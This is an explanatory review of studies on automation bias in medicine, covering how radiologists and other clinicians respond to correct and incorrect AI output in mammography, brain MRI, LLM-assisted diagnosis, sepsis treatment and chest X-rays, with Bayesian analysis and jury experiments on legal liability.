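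The Swedish experiment by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues used the unaltered output of Lunit's Insight MMG, a commercial system that had performed well in earlier studies, including a prospective Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD. With the AI, the radiologists' sensitivity fell and their specificity rose. They missed 39 cancers they had caught without it and caught 16 they had missed.

Almost all the changes in the individual readings behind those totals were dropped flags. Two radiologists shared the role of first reader, and between them they dropped 66 of their 321 flags and added 2. The second reader dropped 102 of 251 and added 4. Most of the dropped flags were false alarms, but 25 of the first reader's and 32 of the second reader's were on women who had cancer. Some of these cancers were still detected because the other reader's flag sent the mammogram to a discussion.

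The AI rarely drew a reader's attention to a cancer they had overlooked. Five of the 6 new flags were on women with cancer, so at least 11 of the 16 additional cancers detected with the AI must have been flagged in the first session too. The radiologists had seen something suspicious in those women but decided in discussion not to recall them, then chose to recall them when they could see the AI's output.

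In the study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, the first reader was easier to sway when the signs of cancer were subtle, but the AI's reassurance on those mammograms was usually right. The reader flagged 100 mammograms with architectural distortion, a subtle sign in which the breast tissue looks pulled out of shape, and 100 with calcifications, which are usually easier to recognise. The reader then dropped 29 of the flags for distortion and 8 of those for calcifications. Of the women whose flags were dropped, 23 of the 29 with distortion were healthy, compared with 3 of the 8 with calcifications, so the reader dropped the flags on 6 cancers with distortion and 5 with calcifications. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues conclude that readers were more likely to drop a flag wrongly when the signs were subtle, which is broader than these data support.

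Tumour size mattered more. The radiologists found 134 invasive cancers of up to 15 mm without the AI and 119 with it. For larger invasive cancers, the numbers were 134 and 128. They also decided faster with the AI, in 13 seconds on average instead of 21. Practice may account for part of this, since the AI session always came second.

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues distinguish two effects, both called automation bias. In one, the AI shifts the reader's threshold for recalling a woman, so missed cancers fall as false alarms rise, or the reverse. In the other, the reader accepts wrong suggestions and makes more errors of every kind. Their own totals look mainly like a threshold shift. A screening programme might even want such a shift, because it would make radiologists more alike in how readily they recall women.

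If so, the direction of the change depends on how the readers perform without the AI. These readers, given a set rich in cancer, recalled far more women than usual, and the AI's output reduced that number. The radiologists who first screened the same women had been less sensitive than the AI, so the same influence might have helped them find more cancers, as AI support did in MASAI, a large Swedish screening trial. Their specificity had almost no room to improve. The net changes in the experiment are therefore weak evidence of the effect the system would have in a clinic.

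The experiment had only three radiologists, so it cannot show how common their behaviour is. The second reader dropped twice as large a share of flags as the first. The lost cancers are still important evidence because the AI was a system that hospitals can buy, used at a threshold meant for screening. Its errors were real, and the test set was not chosen for the AI's failures. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues compare the lost cancers with the results of a pilot study of explanations and priming by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, in which wrong AI information led radiologists to miss 16% of cancers.

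### Eye movements when the AI misses a cancer

In a newer British experiment with the same Lunit system, *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) recruited ten readers from the NHS screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience. They tracked the readers' eyes as they read 60 mammograms without the AI. Six weeks later, the readers read the same mammograms with it. The set was deliberately full of the AI's errors, including 14 cancers it had missed and 14 healthy women in whom it had marked something suspicious.

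Of the 14 cancers the AI missed, the median reader found 71% (10) without the AI and 39% with it. Each reader saw these cancers both with and without the AI, so difficulty cannot explain the drop. The Cologne experiment lacked this control. The design also avoids the main objection to Alberdi's comparison, which is that different people did the aided and unaided reading.

The AI's false marks on healthy women's mammograms did not lead the readers to raise more false alarms. Their specificity on these cases rose from 21% before they saw the marks to 39% afterward. Without the marks, the readers had recalled 11 of the 14 women, so most of these mammograms looked suspicious to people as well as to the software.

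The readers shared about 15 of the AI's 28 errors without its output and about 17 with it, though these totals are approximate because they are sums of medians. The mix of errors clearly changed much more than the total. Shared missed cancers rose from 4 to between 8 and 9, while shared false alarms fell from 11 to about 8 or 9. A missed cancer is usually worse for the woman than an unnecessary recall, so the total alone would hide most of the harm.

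The researchers suggest that false marks made readers less likely to recall someone because readers reviewed the marks quickly and dismissed them. The scores next to the marks may also have reassured readers, since the system marks anything that scores at least 10 out of 100. In an example from AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a healthy woman's mammogram had marks with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something for recall without the AI, and two did with it. In the Swedish experiment, the same system had to give a score of at least 40 for a mammogram to count as flagged. A reader could reasonably take a mark with a score of 10 to mean there was little to worry about.

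Both changes would also appear if readers were generally less willing to recall women in the second session. If their sensitivity held steady on the 26 cancers that the AI had marked correctly, that would rule out this explanation.

In the eye-tracking data, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses in which the eye rests on one spot) per second with the AI and 0.47 without it on the cancers it missed. On the healthy women with false marks, fixations were slightly shorter with the AI, at 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. Eye movements did not change when the AI's output was right. According to Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, the researchers take the lower fixation rate to mean that readers searched less when the AI failed to highlight the right area.

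However, the change is only about one fixation fewer over a 30-second reading. That seems too small to explain why readers missed 32 percentage points more of these cancers, unless the lost fixation was often the one that would have landed on the tumour. It is at least as likely that many readers looked at the tumour and decided it was harmless because the AI had not marked it. Distinguishing these two explanations would require knowing how often each reader fixated on the tumour.

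A Dutch study found a clearer change in where radiologists look. For *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Jessie Gommers and colleagues had 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, half from women with cancer, both with and without AI. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that the radiologists spent more time on areas the AI had flagged and less on the rest of the breast. Overall, they distinguished cancers from healthy tissue better with the AI, but RSNA reports no evidence of a change in average sensitivity, specificity or reading time.

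These results are compatible with the British ones. Looking mainly at flagged areas is efficient when the AI has flagged the tumour, but it risks missing a tumour the AI has not flagged. A better AI fails less often, so its failures have less effect on an overall average. In Taib's study, the AI failed on nearly half the cases. The readers also had little previous experience with AI and used only one vendor's product, so how a radiologist reads after a year of daily use remains an open question.

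### Experience and skill

In Cologne, the very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions much better than the others, but the difference was smaller in Milan. When the altered suggestion came first in Milan, the two least experienced radiologists followed it in 42% of cases and the two most experienced in 30%. With 60 such cases in each group, the difference is seven decisions, which one radiologist's habits could explain.

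In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a 2026 study, radiology residents read mammograms before and after seeing an AI's output and gave a reason for any change they made. When they changed the BI-RADS category, they sometimes said that the AI had pointed out a finding they had overlooked, and about as often that they trusted it more than their own first judgement. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI, so agreement with the AI could make them more confident without their looking at the image again.

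Experience seems to protect readers less when the AI fails to mark a cancer. Taib's readers had a median of 14 years in practice and still missed many more of the cancers that the AI had left unmarked. Povyakalo and colleagues reanalysed the British CAD trial and found the most harm among the most skilled readers. They measured skill as the share of cancers a reader recalled without the program, minus the share of healthy women recalled, and the difficulty of a cancer as the share of unaided readers who missed it.

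The program raised the 44 less skilled readers' sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points on the 45 easier cancers, most of which it had marked correctly. It lowered the 6 most skilled readers' sensitivity on the 15 hardest cancers by 14.5 points (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7). The researchers chose the cutoffs between groups after seeing the data and call the analysis exploratory, so the exact size of the loss deserves little weight.

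Missing marks plausibly misled the stronger readers more because the weaker ones would have missed most of the hard cancers anyway. In Cologne, by contrast, a wrong category could mislead a beginner even on a mammogram that most radiologists would have found easy. A hospital that relies on its best readers to catch what the AI misses may therefore lose some of that protection by showing them the AI's output, even if their average accuracy hardly changes.

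## Wrong suggestions in other medical specialties

Before the Cologne and Milan experiments, researchers had seen wrong advice mislead doctors outside mammography. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), Tschandl and colleagues reported that faulty AI could mislead clinicians at every level of experience, including experts. A year later, Gaube and colleagues gave clinicians advice written by humans, but labelled some of it as coming from an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) reports that wrong advice lowered accuracy similarly whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert. Trust in machines therefore can't be the whole explanation.

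### False alarms on brain scans

An aneurysm is a bulge in an artery wall that can burst and cause a dangerous bleed. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists look for aneurysms in 20 brain scans, with and without a commercial program called mdbrain. The program itself had mistakenly marked something harmless, such as a loop in a blood vessel, on ten of the scans.

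Each radiologist read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart. In each session they had the program's marks for one set of scans but not for the other, so practice should not have favoured either condition. They rated each stretch of artery from 1 (aneurysm certainly absent) to 4 (certainly present) and said what follow-up the patient needed. The table covers the places the program wrongly marked, with 30 readings per group in each condition.

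| Readers, three per group | Rated "certainly absent" without AI | Rated "certainly absent" with AI | Follow-ups advised without AI | Follow-ups advised with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (6 to 12 months of neuroradiology) | 63.3% | 23.3% | 10 | 22 |
| Moderately experienced | 60.0% | 46.7% | 11 | 12 |
| Very experienced | 63.3% | 63.3% | 11 | 9 |

Most of the ratings that rose with the AI had been "certainly absent" without it, so the marks also changed judgements that the radiologists had made confidently. Many of the new ratings may still have been on the "absent" side of the scale. When Kim and colleagues reduced the ratings to yes or no, the inexperienced readers' specificity fell from 81% without the AI to 66% with it, a difference that chance could explain. The change in follow-up was clearer, as these readers advised 12 more examinations with the AI, all MRI scans.

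The same readers' sensitivity rose from 69% to 100% with the program, so a department might accept the extra scans. However, Kim and colleagues had picked the scans for the program's correct and false findings, not for aneurysms it had missed, so the experiment is a poor guide to omission errors. Many of the readers assumed that the makers had tuned the program to miss very little, and showed little concern about what it might overlook. That attitude would expose them to the kind of error found in the British mammography experiments.

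Two radiologists said that for legal reasons they would feel compelled to follow up a marked finding even if they doubted that it was an aneurysm. A reviewer who does this acts on the AI's answer despite disagreeing with it, but an experiment that recorded only the diagnosis would count this as resisting the AI's error. This could happen often in practice because only about 2% of people have an aneurysm, and at that rate even an accurate program can produce more false alarms than true findings.

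### Wrong advice from language models

Unlike a mark on a scan, a chatbot's diagnosis comes with an argument, which can be convincing even when it is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

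Physicians with error-free recommendations scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those with flawed ones. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians with error-free recommendations also put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% in the other group.

These averages cover all six cases, but only three had a planted error. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the gap on the flawed cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably even larger. But no group worked without advice, so some of the gap is the benefit of correct advice rather than the harm of wrong advice.

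In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomised 111 early-stage medical students to receive correct AI explanations, misleading ones, or none as a control. Misleading explanations significantly lowered accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it over no explanation. Because correct explanations helped these students little, the loss of that help can't account for most of the harm.

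Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent text makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that had tested this directly. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a later dermatology experiment that comes close. In this 2026 study, led by Orson Xu, nearly 800 people, ranging from members of the public to primary care physicians, judged skin conditions with an AI tool that explained its reasoning in plain language. Among lay people, these explanations produced the largest gain in accuracy when the AI was right, about 13%, and the largest loss when it was wrong, about 21%. The physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave a persuasive explanation for a wrong diagnosis.

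### Experience

Medical students in the dermatology study deferred to wrong advice more than the physicians did. Xu suggests that an expert can test an explanation against existing knowledge, whereas a beginner may treat it as part of the evidence. The brain scans fit this account, because someone who has seen hundreds of harmless vessel loops can recognise one at the marked spot.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, similarly found that wrong feedback harmed students' accuracy more than that of the group as a whole. Participants answered before and after seeing an AI's verdict and a heat map. Wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points across all participants and by 9.6 among students. Correct feedback raised accuracy by about 13 points both among students and across the whole group.

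This is harder to reconcile with Tschandl's misled experts and with Povyakalo and colleagues' finding that computer aid hurt the performance of skilled mammogram readers most. One difference is that a false mark directs an expert to a particular spot, where experience can expose the mistake, while a missing mark gives no indication of where to look.

Rosbach and colleagues found that, among the pathologists who estimated tumour cells, those with more professional experience relied less on the AI, as did those who had been more confident in their unaided estimates. Pathologists who were more confident during the aided session, however, relied on it more. A hospital therefore can't treat a reviewer's confidence in an aided answer as a sign that the reviewer checked it independently.

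In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians diagnosing autism in children were right 62.5% of the time when an AI system suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% of the time when it suggested a wrong one. They tended to feel more confident with the system on, although the difference just missed statistical significance. Here too, their confidence did not depend on whether the system was right.

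### Time pressure

Rosbach and colleagues tested whether doctors rely more on an AI when hurried by putting a time limit on half of the images in each session. Participants abandoned correct judgements for the AI's wrong ones about as often with the limit as without it, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth under the limit.

The AI's estimate also gained weight in the final answer when time was short, though the pathologist's own still counted for slightly more.

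Relying on the AI was reasonable in itself, because its estimates improved the pathologists' average accuracy and offset some of the accuracy they lost under the time limit when working unaided. Rosbach and colleagues point out that moving halfway towards good, independent advice is generally rational, and that people usually move only about 30% of the way. They cite a study in which general practitioners assessing cancer risk moved 54% of the way towards an AI's estimate. But a pathologist who moves halfway towards every estimate does so even when the estimate is bad.

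Some earlier experiments found that people depend more on automation under time limits, while others found that they depend less. The time it takes to consult the machine may matter, since an estimate already on the screen can be used immediately but a long recommendation has to be read.

### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

In most of these experiments, the doctors never learned whether the AI had been right, though in practice they sometimes do. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether doctors who get this feedback stop following a system whose predictions keep failing. They ran two experiments with a total of 223 physicians recruited online.

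Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI labeled half of them highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half not very sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were worthless, because patients in both categories had the same chance of recovery.

| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
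|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "High sensitivity" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Correct rating of the drug's effectiveness (0 to 100) | 50 | 0 |
| Average rating for "high sensitivity" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating for "low sensitivity" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |

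After 60 patients, the physicians still believed the drug worked better in the group the AI had favoured. Their ratings differed by about 20 points in both experiments.

Following the AI also left physicians with less of the evidence that could have shown it was wrong. In the first experiment, the average physician treated 27 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients, so only three untreated patients could show how many would have recovered anyway. In the other group, the average physician left 13 patients untreated, and the average rating for that group was almost exactly right. Physicians also saw more treated patients recover in the "high sensitivity" group, about 19 compared with 12 in the other group, but only because they had treated more patients there.

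This explanation works less well for the second experiment, where the drug did nothing. The average physician left 19 "low sensitivity" patients untreated. Most of these patients recovered, yet the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness in this group at 47 out of 100. The AI probably wasn't responsible for all of that error. People easily come to believe in a useless remedy when most patients get better anyway, and the experiment had no group without labels for comparison. The 20-point difference in ratings between the two kinds of patient is a better measure of the labels' effect.

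In the first experiment, physicians who considered the AI more reliable did not follow its labels significantly more than the others, so a hospital could not have identified the most susceptible doctors by asking how much they trusted it. The task was also very artificial, because physicians knew nothing about a patient except the label and were not told whether anyone had validated the AI. A doctor with a patient's history and test results would have other grounds for doubting the AI.

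### Advice that doctors adapted

A reviewer can also start from a wrong suggestion and reach a better decision. Doctors treating sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, must decide how much fluid and how much blood-pressure-raising medication to give. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US critical care physicians up to six difficult written cases. An AI trained on hospital records supplied advice on all but one of each physician's cases. Five sepsis experts had already rated the quality of every possible treatment.

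On these cases, a physician who always took the AI's recommended treatment would have made an optimal choice only 31.8% of the time. Physicians who saw the recommendation made an optimal choice 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.1% for physicians without advice. That improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.077), but physicians who saw the recommendation clearly did not do as badly as the AI.

Physicians who saw the AI's recommendation chose exactly that treatment in 26.8% of decisions, while unaided physicians happened to choose it in 8.0%. Bad recommendations swayed them about as much as good ones. But physicians who received a bad recommendation often chose a treatment one step away from it, such as one with slightly more fluid, and these neighbouring treatments were far more often optimal than those further away. Sivaraman and colleagues call this "advice adaptation" and suggest that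 the recommendation prompted physicians to reconsider the patient. The support for this is thin, since only seven of the 158 participants who left comments wrote that the advice had made them think harder.

Other physicians saw a list of treatments to avoid instead. When the list was poor, they chose treatments on it in 4.1% of decisions, compared with 15.5% for unaided physicians, so the AI led them to avoid good options. They made optimal choices 42.9% of the time, significantly less often than physicians who saw a single recommendation.

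The experiment also illustrates how an AI and its human reviewers can struggle with the same cases. Using the records of 6,928 earlier patients, Sivaraman and colleagues estimated that the AI's treatments would have led to better results overall than the clinicians' own, but this advantage disappeared in several kinds of complex case. Doctors find such cases hard too, and on the experiment's written cases, physicians without the AI's help chose nearly eight different treatments per case on average. An AI that appears excellent across a whole hospital can therefore be weakest on the cases where human reviewers are also least able to catch its errors.

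### Why the sizes differ

Much of the variation in reported effects arises because researchers compare wrong advice with different baselines. *AuntMinnie's AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes another study in the table, in which Sarah Jabbour's team at the University of Michigan showed clinicians biased AI predictions with explanations.

| Task | Accuracy with wrong advice compared with | Difference |
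|---|---|---|
| Mammograms in Cologne, inexperienced readers | Right suggestions | 60 points lower |
| Autism diagnosis | Right suggestions | 22.5 points lower |
| Written cases with ChatGPT, half the advice wrong | Error-free advice on every case | 14 points lower (adjusted) |
| Patient vignettes, Jabbour's team | No AI | About 9 points lower |
| Radiography | The participants' own first answers | 4.8 points lower |

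The larger differences all come from comparisons with correct advice, so they include the benefit of that advice. In the radiography study, correct feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 points and wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8. The gap between the two is about 18 points, but only roughly a quarter of it is harm from wrong feedback.

The type of answer also affects how easily a wrong suggestion leads to an error. When a radiologist chooses among several BI-RADS categories, a small pull towards the AI's category is enough to make the answer wrong by one step. A yes-or-no answer changes only if the pull moves the reviewer across the threshold. In the aneurysm experiment, trainees' ratings shifted much more than their yes-or-no diagnoses. With a treatment plan, reviewers can adjust the AI's advice, as the sepsis physicians did.

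How often the advice is wrong has a less predictable effect. Frequent errors may have made some of the Cologne readers more cautious, but physicians in the Vinas experiments kept using labels that were useless throughout. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, automation bias also appears to vary in size with the interface and with accountability, which is consistent with the radiologists' worries about the legal consequences of ignoring a marked aneurysm.

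These differences also affect meta-analyses, which pool results across studies. *A Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence and Automation Bias in Radiology*, a conference poster from May 2026, pooled five studies and reported an odds ratio of 4.89 (95% confidence interval 2.14 to 11.18). It gives an odds ratio of 15.57 for the inexperienced readers in Cologne. That is close to the odds of a correct answer after a right suggestion divided by the odds after a wrong one, so at least this part of the analysis combines the harm done by wrong suggestions with the loss of the help that right ones give.

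An older meta-analysis, which Rosbach and colleagues cite, covered tasks such as reading electrocardiograms and administering drugs. It found that wrong advice from decision-support systems raised the risk of a wrong judgement by 26%. If unaided doctors erred in 20% of cases, wrong advice would raise their error rate to about 25%, an odds ratio of only about 1.3. In earlier studies, doctors switched from right to wrong in 6% to 11% of decisions. Like the 7% for the pathologists, this is a share of decisions, so it can't be compared directly with a relative increase in risk or an odds ratio.

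Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini pooled six of their own studies, with more than 300 medical professionals, in *Calibrating Reliance*. Participants recorded a diagnosis, saw an AI's advice, and then gave a final answer. In most of the studies, the AI was right about 80% of the time. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched to its answer in 28% of cases. The rate ranged from 13% among radiologists reading knee scans to 44% among orthopaedic specialists reading spinal X-rays.

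The pooled results imply that participants abandoned roughly 15% to 20% of their correct first answers when the AI wrongly disagreed. They also kept nearly two-thirds of their wrong first answers when the AI was right. In these studies, rejecting good advice reduced accuracy more than accepting bad advice did. *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem among eight radiologists diagnosing prostate cancer from MRI scans. The radiologists did better with an AI than alone, but worse than the AI by itself.

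## How reviewers weigh an AI's opinion against their own

The same reviewer can accept bad advice from an AI on one case and reject good advice on another, depending on how they use the advice in forming a judgement and how much weight they give it.

### Where a suggestion takes effect

An AI's suggestion can change where a reviewer looks. Eye trackers have recorded mammogram readers spending more time on the areas an AI had flagged and less on the rest of the breast.

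Seeing an AI's output can also change a reviewer's numerical estimate. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked radiologists how likely it was that a chest X-ray showed a given abnormality. When the radiologists could see an AI's probability, the average gap between their estimate and the AI's was 18.3% smaller than when they could not.

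The evidence is less direct for a shift in the reviewer's threshold, the level of suspicion at which they call a case positive. Researchers can't observe a threshold, so they infer the shift from reviewers' answers, as with the Swedish mammogram readers. But the AI's low scores may have made particular spots look less suspicious to those readers without changing their threshold.

The idea that reviewers stop searching early once they see a suggestion has the weakest support. The Swedish readers decided faster with the AI, but they had already practised on the same images. In the chest X-ray experiment, the AI's output made radiologists about 4% slower. They may still have stopped searching early, since some of the extra time must have gone on reading the AI's figures. A direct test would record what reviewers had not yet examined when they settled on an answer.

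### The ideal reviewer

Bayes' rule gives the conclusion that an ideal reviewer would draw from two pieces of evidence. It is simplest in odds, where an 80% chance of disease is 4 to 1:

odds after seeing the AI's output = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of an AI's output is how many times more common that output is among patients with the disease than among patients without it. To measure what the AI adds to what the reviewer already knows, the ratio must compare patients who look alike to the reviewer.

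Suppose half of a clinic's patients have a disease, and a radiologist and an AI each correctly classify 80% of the ill patients and 80% of the healthy ones. The radiologist thinks a certain patient is ill, which puts the odds of disease at 4 to 1. The AI's output is also positive. How much this should raise the odds depends on how often the two are wrong about the same patients.

| Invented data | Both right | Both wrong | Odds when both call the patient ill | Chance of disease |
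|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 64% | 4% | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| Overlapping errors | 72% | 12% | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| Identical errors | 80% | 20% | 4 to 1 | 80% |

If the reviewer and the AI make errors independently, the AI's agreement quadruples the odds that their shared answer is right. If their errors overlap, perhaps because the same shadow between the ribs misleads both, agreement multiplies the odds by only 1.5. If they always make the same errors, agreement leaves the odds unchanged.

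A radiologist who assumes their errors are independent of the AI's when they overlap expects to be wrong about 1 in 17 of these patients but will be wrong about 1 in 7, and so might skip a confirming test that a patient needs. Economists call the failure to account for this overlap correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a theoretical paper, shows that the overlap reduces the new information in the AI's output, and that a reviewer who neglects it also counts the shared evidence twice. An ideal reviewer would avoid the double-counting but would still get less new information.

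### Radiologists and a chest X-ray algorithm

Agarwal and colleagues measured how far radiologists fall short of this ideal. They recruited 227 radiologists, most through companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals, and gave them X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with an AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. They used a slider to estimate the probability of each abnormality and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up.

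To compare a radiologist's judgements of one patient with and without the AI, the team had 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. Another 35 read 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. The remaining 159 saw each patient only once.

The AI was CheXpert, an algorithm trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays, and it used only the image. Five experienced chest radiologists, who saw both the image and the patient's history, provided the reference answers, so "accuracy" here means agreement with that panel. The main results concern two broad kinds of abnormality, in the lungs and around the heart.

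CheXpert ranked patients more accurately than 78% of the radiologists. A statistically ideal combination of its output and a radiologist's own judgement would have beaten 86% of the radiologists. Yet showing radiologists the output did not improve their accuracy on average, whereas showing them the clinical history reduced the average distance between their probability estimates and the panel's verdict by 4%.

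To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues fitted an equation to the readings they had both with and without the AI. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into a sum, which lets each piece of evidence have its own weight:

log odds with the AI = 0.26 × log likelihood ratio of the AI's output + 0.88 × log odds without the AI

An ideal reviewer would give their own opinion and the AI's evidence a weight of 1 each. The radiologists gave their own opinion close to that weight, but gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of it. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect, and reserve "automation bias" for giving the AI more weight than one's own view. Their definition uses average weights, so a radiologist with automation neglect can still make commission errors.

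The radiologists' second mistake was to treat the AI's signal as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. The equation fitted best when the team calculated the likelihood ratio as if the radiologist had not looked at that X-ray, and versions that allowed for the overlap fitted much worse. Those versions also failed to reproduce how radiologists responded when the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%. In that range, radiologists raised their own probabilities on average, although combining the evidence correctly would have lowered them.

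Suppose 10% of patients have pneumonia, and a radiologist who sees a hazy patch on an X-ray puts the chance at 60%, while the AI puts it at 30%. On its own, the AI's score is evidence for pneumonia because it is three times the usual rate. But the radiologist has already counted the patch. If, among patients with such a patch, healthy ones get a score near 30% twice as often as ill ones, the score is evidence against pneumonia, and the radiologist should lower the estimate to 43%. A radiologist who treats the score as independent evidence and uses the weights from the experiment raises the estimate to 67%.

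The team sorted the readings by what would happen to the AI's evidence if a radiologist treated it as independent. The last column shows how much the distance between the radiologists' probabilities and the panel's verdict changed. That distance, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.22 across the experiment.

| Effect of treating the AI's signal as independent | Share of readings | Change after seeing the AI's output |
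|---|---|---|
| Understates its evidence | 25.1% | 0.095 closer |
| Overstates its evidence | 52.4% | 0.032 further away |
| Reverses its evidence | 22.5% | 0.042 further away |

The gain and the losses, weighted by their shares, almost exactly cancel, which is why the AI changed so many judgements without changing average accuracy. Its output helped most when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, and did harm when the AI was uncertain. It also did harm when radiologists had been confident, without seeing it, that there was no abnormality.

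The panel is a possible weakness because its five radiologists may share errors with other radiologists that an algorithm doesn't make. The team got similar results when it kept only the cases on which the panel's verdict was clear. The weights need more caution, because the team had not registered this part of the analysis in advance and the AI's weight depends on the version of the equation. It is 0.53 in a version that fully allows for the overlap, but that version fits the data less well. In every version, the radiologists gave the AI's view less weight than their own.

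For an abnormality in the lungs, the team also calculated who should decide each case, based on how the radiologists had behaved. If missing a diagnosis is costly enough, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI's output. The calculation is based on costs and accuracy for patients like these and doesn't account for whether a hospital could legally leave the other 49% to an algorithm.

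### How a small weight still lets errors through

Even reviewers who give the AI's opinion little weight on average can be led into its mistakes, because a small shift in their estimate can change the decision in a borderline case. The follow-up choices in the chest X-ray experiment implied that the typical radiologist considered a false alarm half as bad as a miss. A radiologist with those values should order follow-up whenever the chance of disease is above about 33%.

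Suppose again that 10% of patients are ill, and the AI wrongly gives a healthy patient a 90% chance of disease. With the weights from the experiment, a radiologist who would have said 20% ends at 48% and orders an unnecessary test. Another who would have said 5% ends at 19% and doesn't order it. If the patient had been ill, the AI would have corrected the less certain radiologist, but the more confident one would have missed the disease. The same small weight therefore leads reviewers to rely too much on the AI in borderline cases and too little when they feel sure.

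Individual radiologists gave the AI's opinion different weights, and 48% of them became more accurate with the AI. The average weight of 0.26 also does not apply to tasks with other kinds of answer, such as choosing a BI-RADS category.

Whether radiologists would do better by trusting the AI more depends on whether they also stop counting shared evidence twice. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, show mathematically that a more capable AI can make a worker less accurate if the worker neglects this overlap in evidence. Trusting the AI too little may then compensate. In the pneumonia example, a radiologist who gave the AI's score full weight as independent evidence would go from 60% to 85% instead of 67%, even further from the correct 43%. Training that only raises trust could make such errors worse.

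### The legal risk of disagreeing

A reviewer can also follow an AI without believing it, as two radiologists in the brain-scan experiment expected to do for legal reasons. The 33% threshold depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss. If missing something the AI had flagged would be twice as bad for the radiologist as an ordinary miss, the threshold for flagged cases falls to 20%, even though the radiologist's opinion of the image is the same.

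Experiments with mock jurors suggest that the legal worry is reasonable. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public judged two invented lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the case involved no AI, compared with half when an AI had also missed the bleed and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it.

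The same experiment included a missed lung cancer. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that 78.7% of participants sided with the patient's family when the AI had flagged the cancer. Participants were more lenient when they learned how often the AI was wrong. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed in the brain case, this information reduced the share siding with the patient from a half to a third.

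Both lawsuits were about missed disease. A doctor who rightly overrules an AI's false alarm harms nobody and never comes before a jury, so jurors see doctors disagree with an AI mainly when the AI was right. This puts pressure on doctors, mostly to act on whatever an AI flags. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, told Bettelheim that the pressure could lead to more defensive medicine, in which doctors order scans mainly to protect themselves.

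Blame also depends on how the radiologist worked. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a second experiment by Bernstein's group, in which 282 people judged the radiologist who missed the brain bleed. In every version, the AI had flagged the scan, and the patient then received a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleeding worse (AJMC, 2026). Nearly 75% of participants found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care if they had read the scan once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% if they had read it both before and after.

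The second reading did not change the outcome for the patient. Jurors may have credited the radiologist with an independent opinion or just with more effort. A version with both readings after the flag would have helped to distinguish these explanations. The experiment does not show how jurors would react to two readings if the AI had missed the bleed.

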